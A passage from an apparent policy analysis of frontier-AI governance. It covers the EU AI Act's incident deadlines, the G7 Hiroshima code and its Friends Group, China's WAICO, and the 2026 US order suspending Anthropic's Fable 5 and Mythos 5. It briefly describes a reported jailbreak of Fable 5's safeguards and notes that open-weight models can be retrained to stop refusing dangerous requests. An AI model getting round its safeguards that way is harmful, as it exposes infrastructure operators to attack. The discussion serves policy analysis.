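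The Commission's powers also came in stages. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, reports that enforcement starts one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. The AI Office has therefore been able to enforce the duties since August 2026 for models released after they began, but has to wait until August 2027 for older models.

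Suppose a developer learns on a Monday that criminals probably used its model to break into an electricity company. If they did serious and irreversible damage to the operation of the grid, the AI Office should have a report by Wednesday. If they only committed a serious breach of the company's systems, the developer has until Saturday. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, what the developer has done about it and what it thinks the authorities should do. A full analysis of the cause can come later. The G7 code would leave the developer to decide whom to tell and when, and Japan's Act would not require it to report the attack.

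The G7 text is broader in some respects. It covers dangerous capabilities that have not yet hurt anyone, and it encourages developers to share information with each other, researchers and the public, though the G7 can't make them do so. Incident reports to the AI Office are subject to confidentiality rules, so another developer with a similar model may never learn about the attack from them.

The EU rule also has weaknesses. The reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that watches its users less closely will have less to report. The chapter partly addresses this by having companies check police and media reports, social media and incident databases. The experts who led the drafting also worried about staffing, and in July 2025 they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies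 would be subject to the strictest duties, but warned that the number could rise sharply because the Act identifies the models covered partly by the computing power used to train them. Most organisations that report to the OECD would never have to file an incident report with the AI Office.

### Can a voluntary text protect anyone's rights?

CAIDP argued in a June 2025 statement that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". The argument concerns people harmed by AI systems, who need to know what the company owed them and need a court or regulator with the power to act. The G7 code provides neither, and a company can drop it at any time. CAIDP therefore wanted the G7 countries to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI. It also wanted transparency, human oversight and a way to contest decisions for every AI system that affects people's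 rights.

CAIDP called the Hiroshima AI Process "critical progress" and belongs to the Partners' Community, the group of organisations that supports it. But CAIDP complains that governments may go no further than the process.

Defenders of the process reply that voluntary reporting prepares companies and governments for legislation, because companies learn to describe their practices in shared terms and governments learn what they can reasonably demand. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2023, writing that the code could become a baseline for domestic regulation if enough governments and companies endorsed it. At the event in Tokyo, Arisa Ema explained that a report to the OECD does not count as compliance with Japan's Act, but can help a company work out what it may have to disclose. Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose adding some of the missing protections, such as a means of redress,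 to the voluntary text.

The record since 2023 gives only modest support to the idea that the code prepared the way for binding law. The EU had proposed its own binding law two years before the G7 wrote the code, so it didn't need the code as preparation. Japan weakened its wording on the code from "should comply" to "encouraged to refer". No G7 country seems to have made answering the OECD's questionnaire a legal requirement.

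Governments could also use a voluntary text as an argument against a binding one. In November 2023, about three weeks after the G7 published its code, three of its members, France, Germany and Italy, proposed that the EU rely on codes of conduct for foundation models instead of the stricter rules then under discussion. Other negotiators did not accept this, and the final AI Act contains binding duties.

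### The climate precedent

Defenders of the code can point to climate reporting, where voluntary disclosure came before law. According to Saeri and colleagues, companies first reported their emissions in inconsistent formats, and researchers collected what was available. In 2017 an international task force published recommendations that gave companies a common vocabulary, and these later became part of mandatory international standards. Saeri and colleagues place AI at the start of the same path, with the OECD's framework as a first attempt at a common format.

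A 2021 study by Downar and colleagues found that after the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers. The comparison with peers matters because other factors, such as new technology or a weak economy, might have reduced emissions everywhere in those years.

The British requirement took effect in 2013, four years before the task force made its recommendations, so the common vocabulary of 2017 had nothing to do with the 8 percent. Voluntary reporting did come first in a looser sense, because investors had been asking large companies for emissions figures since the early 2000s. But companies elsewhere in Europe had received the same requests, and only the British companies had to publish. The study is therefore good evidence for a mandate, but it offers little evidence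 on whether years of voluntary reporting made the mandate possible. On this point the precedent helps CAIDP at least as much as its opponents.

It also transfers poorly to AI. Investors can compare two companies' emissions in tonnes, and a company that wants a better figure has to emit less or falsify its accounts. AI safety has no equivalent unit. If governments made companies publish the number of serious incidents involving their models, a company could improve its figure either by making its models safer or by looking less hard for incidents.

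A British-style study of the EU's new powers would be hard to do. Nearly all the leading Western developers sell in Europe, so a researcher would have few similar companies outside the rules to compare them with.

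## Countries and developers inside and outside the process

The G7 members wrote the guiding principles and the code themselves, and since 2024 Japan has been asking other governments to support them. By August 2026, 70 countries and regions had done so. China is not among them, although Chinese companies make the most capable open-weight models, which are as easy to get in the G7 countries as elsewhere.

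### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

Kishida launched the Friends Group on 2 May 2024 at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, which Japan chaired that year. He called on members to work together as "nations united by a common purpose", according to the Japanese news platform Nordot (2024). The group started with 49 countries and regions. As Habuka and Socol de la Osa note, most of them were OECD members, so their governments had already accepted the OECD's AI principles and agreed to little that was new by joining.

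Japan wanted to reach further. In slides from March 2025, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gave the aim as closer cooperation with many countries beyond the G7, including developing countries, which would receive training. About 40 governments had come to Tokyo that February for the group's first meeting in person, where Japan also launched the Partners' Community for companies, international bodies and civil society groups. Both have grown steadily:

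| Date | Friends Group (countries and regions) | Partners' Community (organisations) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | Not yet founded |
| February 2025 | 55 | 16 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August 2026 | 70 | 52 (in October) |

The latest totals are those that the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*. The 70 are 69 countries and the EU.

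Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) lists the Friends Group's members as of October 2025. Every OECD country except Switzerland was a member. The 20 members from outside the OECD included India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Eight members were from Southeast Asia, but only three were from Africa (Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria).

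China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan had not joined. Of the five countries that made up BRICS until 2024, only India had. Another 12 countries joined by August 2026. Peru and Switzerland must be among them, because both sent ministers to the group's March 2026 meeting as members. Brazil attended that meeting only as an observer. China and Russia almost certainly did not join, because it would have been major news in Japan if either had.

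### What members sign up to

Joining the Friends Group means "supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process", according to the ministry's *Supporters* page. Governments make no promise about their own laws. Kishida went further at the launch, saying that the members and Japan would work to implement the principles and the code, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. But the code's actions are for companies, so a government can implement it only by encouraging or requiring companies to follow it. The group doesn't check whether any government has tried.

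The OECD's reports suggest that membership has had little effect on companies. The 25 organisations that reported under version 1 came from nine countries, so 48 of the 57 countries on the October 2025 list had no organisation reporting. 春夏冬 similarly argues that enlarging the group, as Japan plans to do, won't by itself produce more reports.

Members of the Friends Group have no vote on the texts. The code belongs to the G7, and the plan the group adopted in March 2026 includes no project to revise it. Members have had a better chance of influencing the OECD's questionnaire, because the OECD announced the pilot of version 2.0 at their March meeting. Even so, the clearest change from outside the G7 came from India's AI summit rather than the group.

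The G7 also decides who attends its discussions. In October 2026 its digital ministers invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to an online meeting. Four of these countries belong to the Friends Group, but all the guests took part only in the session on protecting young people online. The G7 members discussed the security of frontier AI models with only the OECD also present.

Joining the Partners' Community is similarly easy. Organisations support the spirit of the process and the activities of the Friends Group, and don't have to send the OECD a report. The October 2025 list included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, the World Bank and the UN Development Programme, but not Meta, xAI or Mistral AI.

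### The Action Plan 2026

The Friends Group held its second meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. According to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), 34 of the 66 members attended and nine of them sent ministers. At the end they announced an action plan for the coming year, which the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) published with a list of voluntary projects:

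- workshops on the OECD AI principles and the reporting framework, led by the OECD, Japan and Thailand
- seminars on governing AI, led by Japan, Egypt, Singapore and ten companies and other organisations
- a study of how the Hiroshima AI Process fits with other governance rules, led by Japan, Singapore and Fayston Preparatory School, the South Korean school that has reported to the OECD
- websites that share examples of useful AI
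- training, including courses in Japan run by the World Bank and the Japanese ministry

Only four of the 66 members have a ministry or regulator leading a project, namely Japan, Thailand, Egypt and Singapore. Japan is the only G7 government among them, although Britain's foreign ministry was due to co-host a workshop in Thailand. Companies and international bodies supply most of the other projects, and several listed things they were already doing. The software company Autodesk described the transparency cards it had published for its products, and KDDI described its existing website on AI security.

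Some projects are more substantial. Singapore planned to compare the code with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guide to AI governance, which would help companies that work under both. It also planned a session on the risks of AI agents. SaferAI, the French non-profit that advised on the OECD's questions, planned a workshop on modelling large-scale risks to society from frontier AI. This project is the closest to the dangers listed in action 1 of the code. No project commits a developer to a new safety test or to any limit on its releases.

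The largest promises concern development. The UN Development Programme said it would help more than 20 countries with AI strategy in 2026 and mobilise $10 billion, which it expects to lead to 40 million jobs by 2035. Such a result would be hard to credit to the Friends Group, since the programme works on AI in developing countries anyway.

### Who should write the rules

In its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, an advisory body to the UN secretary-general examined which countries had taken part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the G7's. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none, and only seven had taken part in all of them. Those seven must have been the G7 countries, since one of the initiatives was their own.

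António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that technology that affects everyone "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He did not name the G7. China's premier, Li Qiang, had warned in the same city a year earlier that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Both men had an interest in the argument, because Guterres led an organisation in which every state has a seat and Li represented the largest country that the G7 had left out.

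Japanese officials have unintentionally given the critics some support. At the October 2026 ministers' meeting, Fujii Hisayuki, the minister for internal affairs and communications, said one of three contributions Japan could make was to use the Friends Group to share the G7's values with the world. He didn't mention anything the G7 might learn or adopt from other countries. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also openly states a commercial aim, the global expansion of Japan's AI business.

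Naím defends small clubs on the grounds that others can join later, and Natorski defends the Hiroshima AI Process the same way. The foreign ministry presents the Friends Group, along with training and joint projects, as a way to bring the principles and the code to the global South. In the week of the March meeting, for example, it invited AI policy officials from seven countries, including Brazil and the Philippines, to Japan.

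The G7's speed also supports its defenders' case. It agreed on a code of conduct 164 days after the leaders' lunch in Hiroshima. The UN took about 17 months after its advisory body's final report to appoint the members of a scientific panel, even though the panel's task is to assess evidence, which is easier to agree on than rules.

These replies answer the complaint about access better than the complaint about authorship. A government can join the Friends Group in a day and get help from it, but if it dislikes a clause in the code, it can only stay out or join anyway. The harm is limited as long as the code remains voluntary. The Financial Action Task Force, by contrast, can name and pressure countries that ignore its standards, so a country is worse off if it has no say in writing them. If governments began requiring companies that bid for public contracts to report under the code, the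 countries that had no part in writing it would have a much stronger grievance. Until then, the G7 could meet most of the objection with little effort by letting Friends Group members propose and debate amendments to the "living document".

### Chinese developers and the OECD's questionnaire

A Chinese developer can't submit a report, because China meets none of the OECD's three conditions on where an organisation must be based. A subsidiary in an eligible country, such as Germany, might qualify, but its report would cover its own practices and not necessarily those of the parent company that trains the models.

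Eligibility to report doesn't depend on membership in the Friends Group. A Brazilian company can report because Brazil adopted the OECD's principles in 2019, even though Brazil has only been an observer in the Friends Group. A company from a Friends Group country can't report unless its government also meets one of the OECD's three conditions. China could in theory make its companies eligible by adopting the OECD's principles. It accepted the G20's similar principles in 2019, so the obstacle is more political than practical. It is unclear whether the OECD's members would welcome China's adoption.

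China's exclusion looks odd given that it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 published its texts. The signatories, who included the United States and the EU, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were particularly worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, which are also on the G7's list of dangers.

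The Bletchley text is mainly about what governments would do. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, cooperating where appropriate. They also wrote that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. But they left out the details in the G7 code, such as the contents of a transparency report or protection for model weights. By signing the Bletchley text, China accepted the G7's view of the most serious dangers without endorsing its instructions to developers.

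Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, accepted the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments drawn up by a government-backed Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data, and be more open about their models' capabilities and limits. These commitments overlap with several of the code's actions and are just as voluntary. Readers outside China have no common set of published reports to check for results.

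### China's alternatives and the UN's

China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the G7 published the code. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report from a European project that follows standards policy in China, highlights two of the initiative's principles. One is respect for national sovereignty when countries deploy AI, and the other is that AI should be a global public good, developed under the UN to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

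Li turned this into a proposal for an organisation on 26 July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai that drew participants from 73 countries and regions, according to Fudan University. For a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to the Chinese financial news service Yicai.

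WAICO differs from the Friends Group in having a founding agreement, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, and any state may join. SESEC lists three priorities:

- training and technical cooperation for developing countries
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it
- support for the UN's work on AI

The organisation also aims to reduce risks, but none of its three priorities involves testing models for dangerous capabilities or asking developers to publish anything. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members cover nearly half the world's territory and population. The population figure looks too high, and about two-fifths is closer. The Friends Group covers a similar share of the population, largely because it includes India while the organisation includes China.

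At least eight countries belong to both the Friends Group and the Chinese-led organisation: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Serbia and Viet Nam. This overlap makes the two groups look less like hostile camps. Both offer training, and neither requires a member to leave the other, so a government with little AI industry of its own has good reason to join both. The overlap also weakens Japan's claim that the Friends Group spreads a common approach, since a government can support the spirit of the G7 texts and help found a Chinese-led organisation in the same year. The Chinese-led organisation has a legitimacy problem too. SESEC thinks it is unclear whether its members will have a real say or will simply adopt standards led by China.

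China and the United States also agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, CGTN. For the most dangerous capabilities, these talks could matter more than either group, because most of the leading developers are in these two countries.

The UN is the only forum that includes every government. In 2024 its General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus. The United States led the first, which China co-sponsored, and China led the second, which the G7 countries co-sponsored. In August 2025 the Assembly set the terms of two new bodies, also by consensus. One is an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence each year but don't prescribe policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026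 over US objections. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others, with sessions scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can give developers instructions, even voluntary ones, so neither replaces the code. The panel could, however, give governments inside and outside the G7 the same account of the risks.

### Why the gap over China matters

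The strongest reason to care about developers outside the process is that they are close behind those inside it. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared models' benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). By his calculation, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

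An average over many benchmarks is a rough guide to danger. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, about twice Raschka's overall figure. Even that lag is short compared with the time governments take to act.

The company with the cyber-capable model might follow the code and offer the model only to vetted security teams. If the gap holds, anyone could download an open-weight model with similar skills within about seven months. They could retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and its developer couldn't close their accounts or take the model back. The first company's restraint would still help if the security teams used those months to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

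Bringing Chinese developers into the process would not by itself change this, because the code doesn't tell anyone to keep weights private. Amazon and Mistral AI publish weights too. More immediately, the Chinese developers' absence leaves readers with less information. Readers can look up OpenAI's answer to the OECD's question about capability thresholds, but they will find no answer from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose models G7 companies can run on their own computers.

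### Would a club that included China have agreed on less?

Defenders of a small club would say that China's absence made the code possible, and there is good evidence for this. The code's preamble condemns AI that weakens democracy, and action 1 lists threats to democratic values and human rights among the dangers to test for. China's rules for generative AI, from the summer of 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". It is hard to imagine wording on political content that China and the G7 would both sign and that would still be useful to developers. Russia and Iran's obstruction at UNESCO and the lack of a developer code at Bletchley also support this argument.

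The argument is weaker for the catastrophic risks. China signed a warning about biotechnology and cyberattacks within two days of the G7's, so those items would probably have stayed in the G7 text if China had taken part. Zhipu AI also signed the Seoul commitments, which are stricter than the G7 code on thresholds and on halting development. The Seoul text may have been both stricter and more inclusive because its signatories were companies rather than governments and didn't have to agree about democracy.

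The G7 probably gained a fuller code by leaving China out, though most of the gain was in the passages on rights and values. It could have kept those passages and still let Chinese developers answer the OECD's questionnaire, because answering it gives a company no say over the code. But G7 governments might not want a Chinese company to appear under the Hiroshima AI Process brand, particularly while the secretariat doesn't check what companies write, and Beijing would probably prefer its companies to work through the new organisation in Shanghai.

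## How G7 governments dealt with frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France, the US government barred all foreign nationals from two new models from the American developer Anthropic. The other six members and the EU had helped write a code for companies like Anthropic, but they had no say in this decision and no comparable model of their own. For the previous eighteen months, the G7 had worked mainly on getting more businesses and public offices to use AI.

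### Canada's year of adoption and prosperity

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025, and in June the leaders adopted a Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity at Kananaskis, Alberta. According to *G7 France*, the G7 Research Group's book for the Evian summit, Canada then launched two schemes for AI in government, the GovAI Grand Challenge and the G7 AI Network, and a roadmap to help small and medium-sized companies adopt AI. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, calculates that 47 percent of the commitments in the Kananaskis declarations concerned digital matters, a larger share than at any earlier summit.

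The ministers reported progress in Montreal on 9 December 2025. Their *G7 2025 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* covers a guide to practical uses of AI for small companies, a toolkit for deploying it responsibly, and a planned catalogue of AI tools that governments could share. The G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), published the same day, describes steps that companies, business associations and policymakers could take.

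The ministers gave the Hiroshima AI Process about two sentences. They said the toolkit built on its outcomes, welcomed interest in the reporting framework, and encouraged the OECD to address a weakness by helping readers understand the published reports. They asked nothing new of the companies that build the most capable models.

The G7 had a sensible reason for this emphasis, since most of its members have few leading AI developers and stand to gain from AI mainly by using it. But it also meant that the G7 published little about how models might be misused during a year when they improved quickly.

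### France and the Paris declaration

France took over the G7 presidency in January 2026 and kept most of Canada's agenda. In the *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), agreed in Paris on 29 May, ministers set four priorities: secure AI, its adoption by smaller companies, the digital sector's use of energy and resources, and protecting children online. They also published a common vocabulary for degrees of openness in AI, because people use "open" for anything from a model with public weights to one with public training data and code.

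The ministers listed security first. They said that AI systems may have design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and that malicious people may misuse them for cyberattacks or to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". The 2023 code had a longer list, which also covered nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves or train other models. The ministers didn't mention the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system.

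They praised version 2.0 of the reporting framework, which the OECD had launched the day before, and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making risk assessments more consistent. They also promised talks on how to compare different ways of assessing AI risk. The talks would include the OECD and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. Neither step set a binding deadline for developers or governments.

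### What happened to the word "safe"

In 2023 the G7 wrote of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". In Paris the ministers wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI". They had already used the new phrase in Montreal, so France did not invent it. It may go back to Kananaskis, since the ministers were carrying out the leaders' June 2025 statement.

No G7 government seems to have explained the change in public. The most likely reason is the new administration that took office in Washington in January 2025. The following month, Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at about the same time, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name that June. The international network of these institutes later did the same. Because the G7 works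 by consensus, one reluctant member could have kept the word out. This is an inference from the timing, and nobody has published an account of the negotiations.

Individual members kept using the words "safe" and "safety". The British government's web page for the G7 declaration of 29 May lists "AI safety" as its first subject, though the ministers had headed that part "Promoting Secure AI". In October, Japan's communications minister, Fujii Hisayuki, still spoke of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The words appeared in a joint text again in November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) states that advanced AI should be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

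The difference between "security" and "safety" is partly one of substance. Security usually means protection against an attacker, while safety also covers unintended harm by a system. Apart from the reference to design flaws, the risks in the Paris declaration fit fairly well under security. By October, however, the French presidency was writing about unintended behaviour and loss of control under the heading of security, so leaving out the word "safety" had not kept the subject off the agenda for long.

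### The order of 12 June

In April 2026, Anthropic shared its Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too good at finding software flaws for wider release. In early June it released Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards. Fable 5 passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, was for invited organisations that defend computer systems, and about 200 firms had access to Mythos by then (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

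According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a US export control directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

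The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model.

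This is Anthropic's account, and the company was losing business by the hour. The government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic's own record gives some support to the government's caution. It had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release only two months before, and it conceded that somebody would probably find a jailbreak that worked broadly. But before releasing Fable 5, it had spent weeks testing the model's safeguards with outside groups, including the US government. Anthropic also wanted governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds.

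The two sides had also been in conflict for months. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. The conflict may have reduced trust on both sides, but there is no public evidence that the June order was a reprisal.

### Evian and the "trusted partners"

Allied officials raised the problem with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, on the sidelines of a dinner on 15 June, the first evening of the summit, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. They wanted a scheme to let a limited number of "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models despite the ban. The leaders discussed it the next day, according to three diplomatic sources cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

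The partners could be countries or companies, according to Internazionale's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). No published text specified which. If they were countries, a G7 government might have been able to give its own hospitals, banks and power companies access. If they were companies, Washington would presumably decide case by case, without involving the foreign government.

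France argued for the scheme on defensive grounds. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, France saw a danger in attackers getting the models, but also in allies going without them when they needed better tools to protect energy, water, communications and health networks. A model that finds flaws in a water company's software helps whoever uses it first, and an ally without access must rely on American defenders to find the same flaws and pass them on.

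On 17 June the leaders had lunch with about a dozen heads of technology companies. The guest list included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of smaller firms from the other member countries, according to the Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Among the smaller firms were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. Only one earlier summit, at Deauville in 2011, had included company leaders in a formal session, according to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026). The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, described the large AI companies at Evian as "quasi-diplomatic players".

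At the lunch, Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards, while Altman called for an international testing forum, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition at the G7* (Constantin, 2026). The details of the coalition proposal are uncertain because they come from two anonymous people who spoke to the broadcaster CNBC. Amodei's proposal of American leadership is striking because it came five days after the American order, but his company sells worldwide and has an obvious interest in an arrangement that Washington and its allies both accept. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

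### What the leaders wrote down

The leaders adopted nine statements at Evian, on subjects ranging from Ukraine and critical minerals to cancer. None was about frontier AI. They addressed the subject collectively only in one paragraph of their G7 statement on growth, where they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI with supervisors and technology companies. They also asked an existing group of financial cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more with other G7 groups. They did not mention access to models. In a passage of the same statement that was mainly about energy, they called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions".

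The French president, Emmanuel Macron, described a larger agreement than the one the leaders had published. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he said the group was working on a platform through which a number of democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information about cybersecurity. He wanted to keep the models from authoritarian regimes and from people who might attack democratic societies, but added that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He said ministers would finish the work in September. Macron was speaking as host at the end of the summit, and the other leaders had not formally endorsed his account.

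### How the order ended

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 again to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes them as American. The same phrase had been used at Evian, but these partners were companies acceptable to the US government, and no allied government helped choose them. Meanwhile, at the administration's request, OpenAI was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had approved. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," Altman wrote.

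The Commerce Department lifted the order entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with it on protocols for current and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not keep these commitments.

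After the ban ended, the allies no longer needed an exemption from it, and the G7 seems never to have set up the trusted partners scheme. In mid-July, Bitter still described it as a reported initiative. It doesn't appear in 春夏冬's detailed account of the ministers' meeting in October.

It is hard to tell whether the discussions at Evian helped to end the ban. Macron had talked to Amodei about ways around it, and the outcry may have encouraged officials to settle quickly. But the known negotiations were between Anthropic's executives and the Commerce Department, and all the terms Lutnick listed concerned the company's dealings with Washington. None gave allies a right to be notified, to receive an explanation or to be consulted if Washington imposed another ban.

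### The chair's statement of 20 October

The follow-up to Evian was slow. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international organisation to tackle AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). Four weeks later the digital ministers met online, and France published a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI models. A chair's statement is the host's summary of a discussion, so it commits the other governments to less than a jointly agreed declaration would.

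According to 春夏冬, who worked from the Japanese government's provisional translation, France divided the risks into two groups. The first covered cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second covered misuse by malicious people, with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological capabilities as examples, as in Paris. France also recognised that the risks are inherently global because companies develop and deploy frontier models across borders. The statement attributes that judgement to the French presidency, not to the members jointly, perhaps because some members would have resisted it.

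The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage of a model's life, including before they put it on the market. This brought the G7 back to the approach of action 1 of the code, but the statement did not say which measures the ministers preferred. They found that their national approaches were converging in several ways. 春夏冬 points out that the ministers discussed managing development across borders, not stopping it, although the Japanese Communist Party's members of parliament had asked Japan's government to press for a halt.

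The other main subject was sharing information. France wrote that the members needed a coordinated approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about the risks of frontier models and incidents involving them. This would fill a gap in the code, whose information-sharing provisions apply only to companies. The October text still left out what would count as an incident, how quickly one government should tell another, and whether it should pass on what a company had told it in confidence.

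France suggested using existing bodies and schemes rather than creating a new testing body, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. It named the international network of testing institutes, the main standards organisations, the OECD's working party on AI governance and the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. The framework is therefore one of several recognised sources for the G7's work on frontier AI. Officials could use its reports to compare how developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The reports would be of little help on the day of an incident, because companies write them once a year and describe policies rather than events.

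### Four channels and a possible fifth

In a footnote France listed four groups through which G7 officials already deal with the subject. They answer to different ministries:

| Channel | Who takes part | Work on AI in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Officials who prepare the digital ministers' meetings | Paris declaration, October meeting |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies | List of what suppliers should disclose about the parts of an AI system |
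| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors | Statement on AI and cyber risk, planned exercises |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign ministries | None known |

The second group's work is the most practical. Germany and Italy led the negotiation of its "software bill of materials" for AI, a minimum list of the elements of an AI system, which the group published in mid-May 2026. The G7 cybersecurity agencies argue that such a list lets people find risks and vulnerabilities quickly (G7, 2026). If a flaw turns up in a widely used component, a hospital can check whether it has the component without waiting to hear from its supplier.

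The ministers also considered, as one of several options, a special high-level group to coordinate the four, including when a serious frontier AI development moves fast and affects several fields. They did not decide to create it.

The G7 might need someone to coordinate its response to a serious AI incident. Suppose criminals use a frontier model to break into a payment company that serves banks in four G7 countries. The banks would tell their financial supervisors, who can talk to each other through the Cyber Expert Group. The national cybersecurity agencies would study the attack through their own working group. Digital ministries would be the most likely to know the developer and to ask it to block the attackers' accounts. Diplomats would become involved if a foreign state seemed to be behind the attack. Each group might have some of the information needed, but at present no one has the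 job of combining it or of asking the US government to act if the developer is American.

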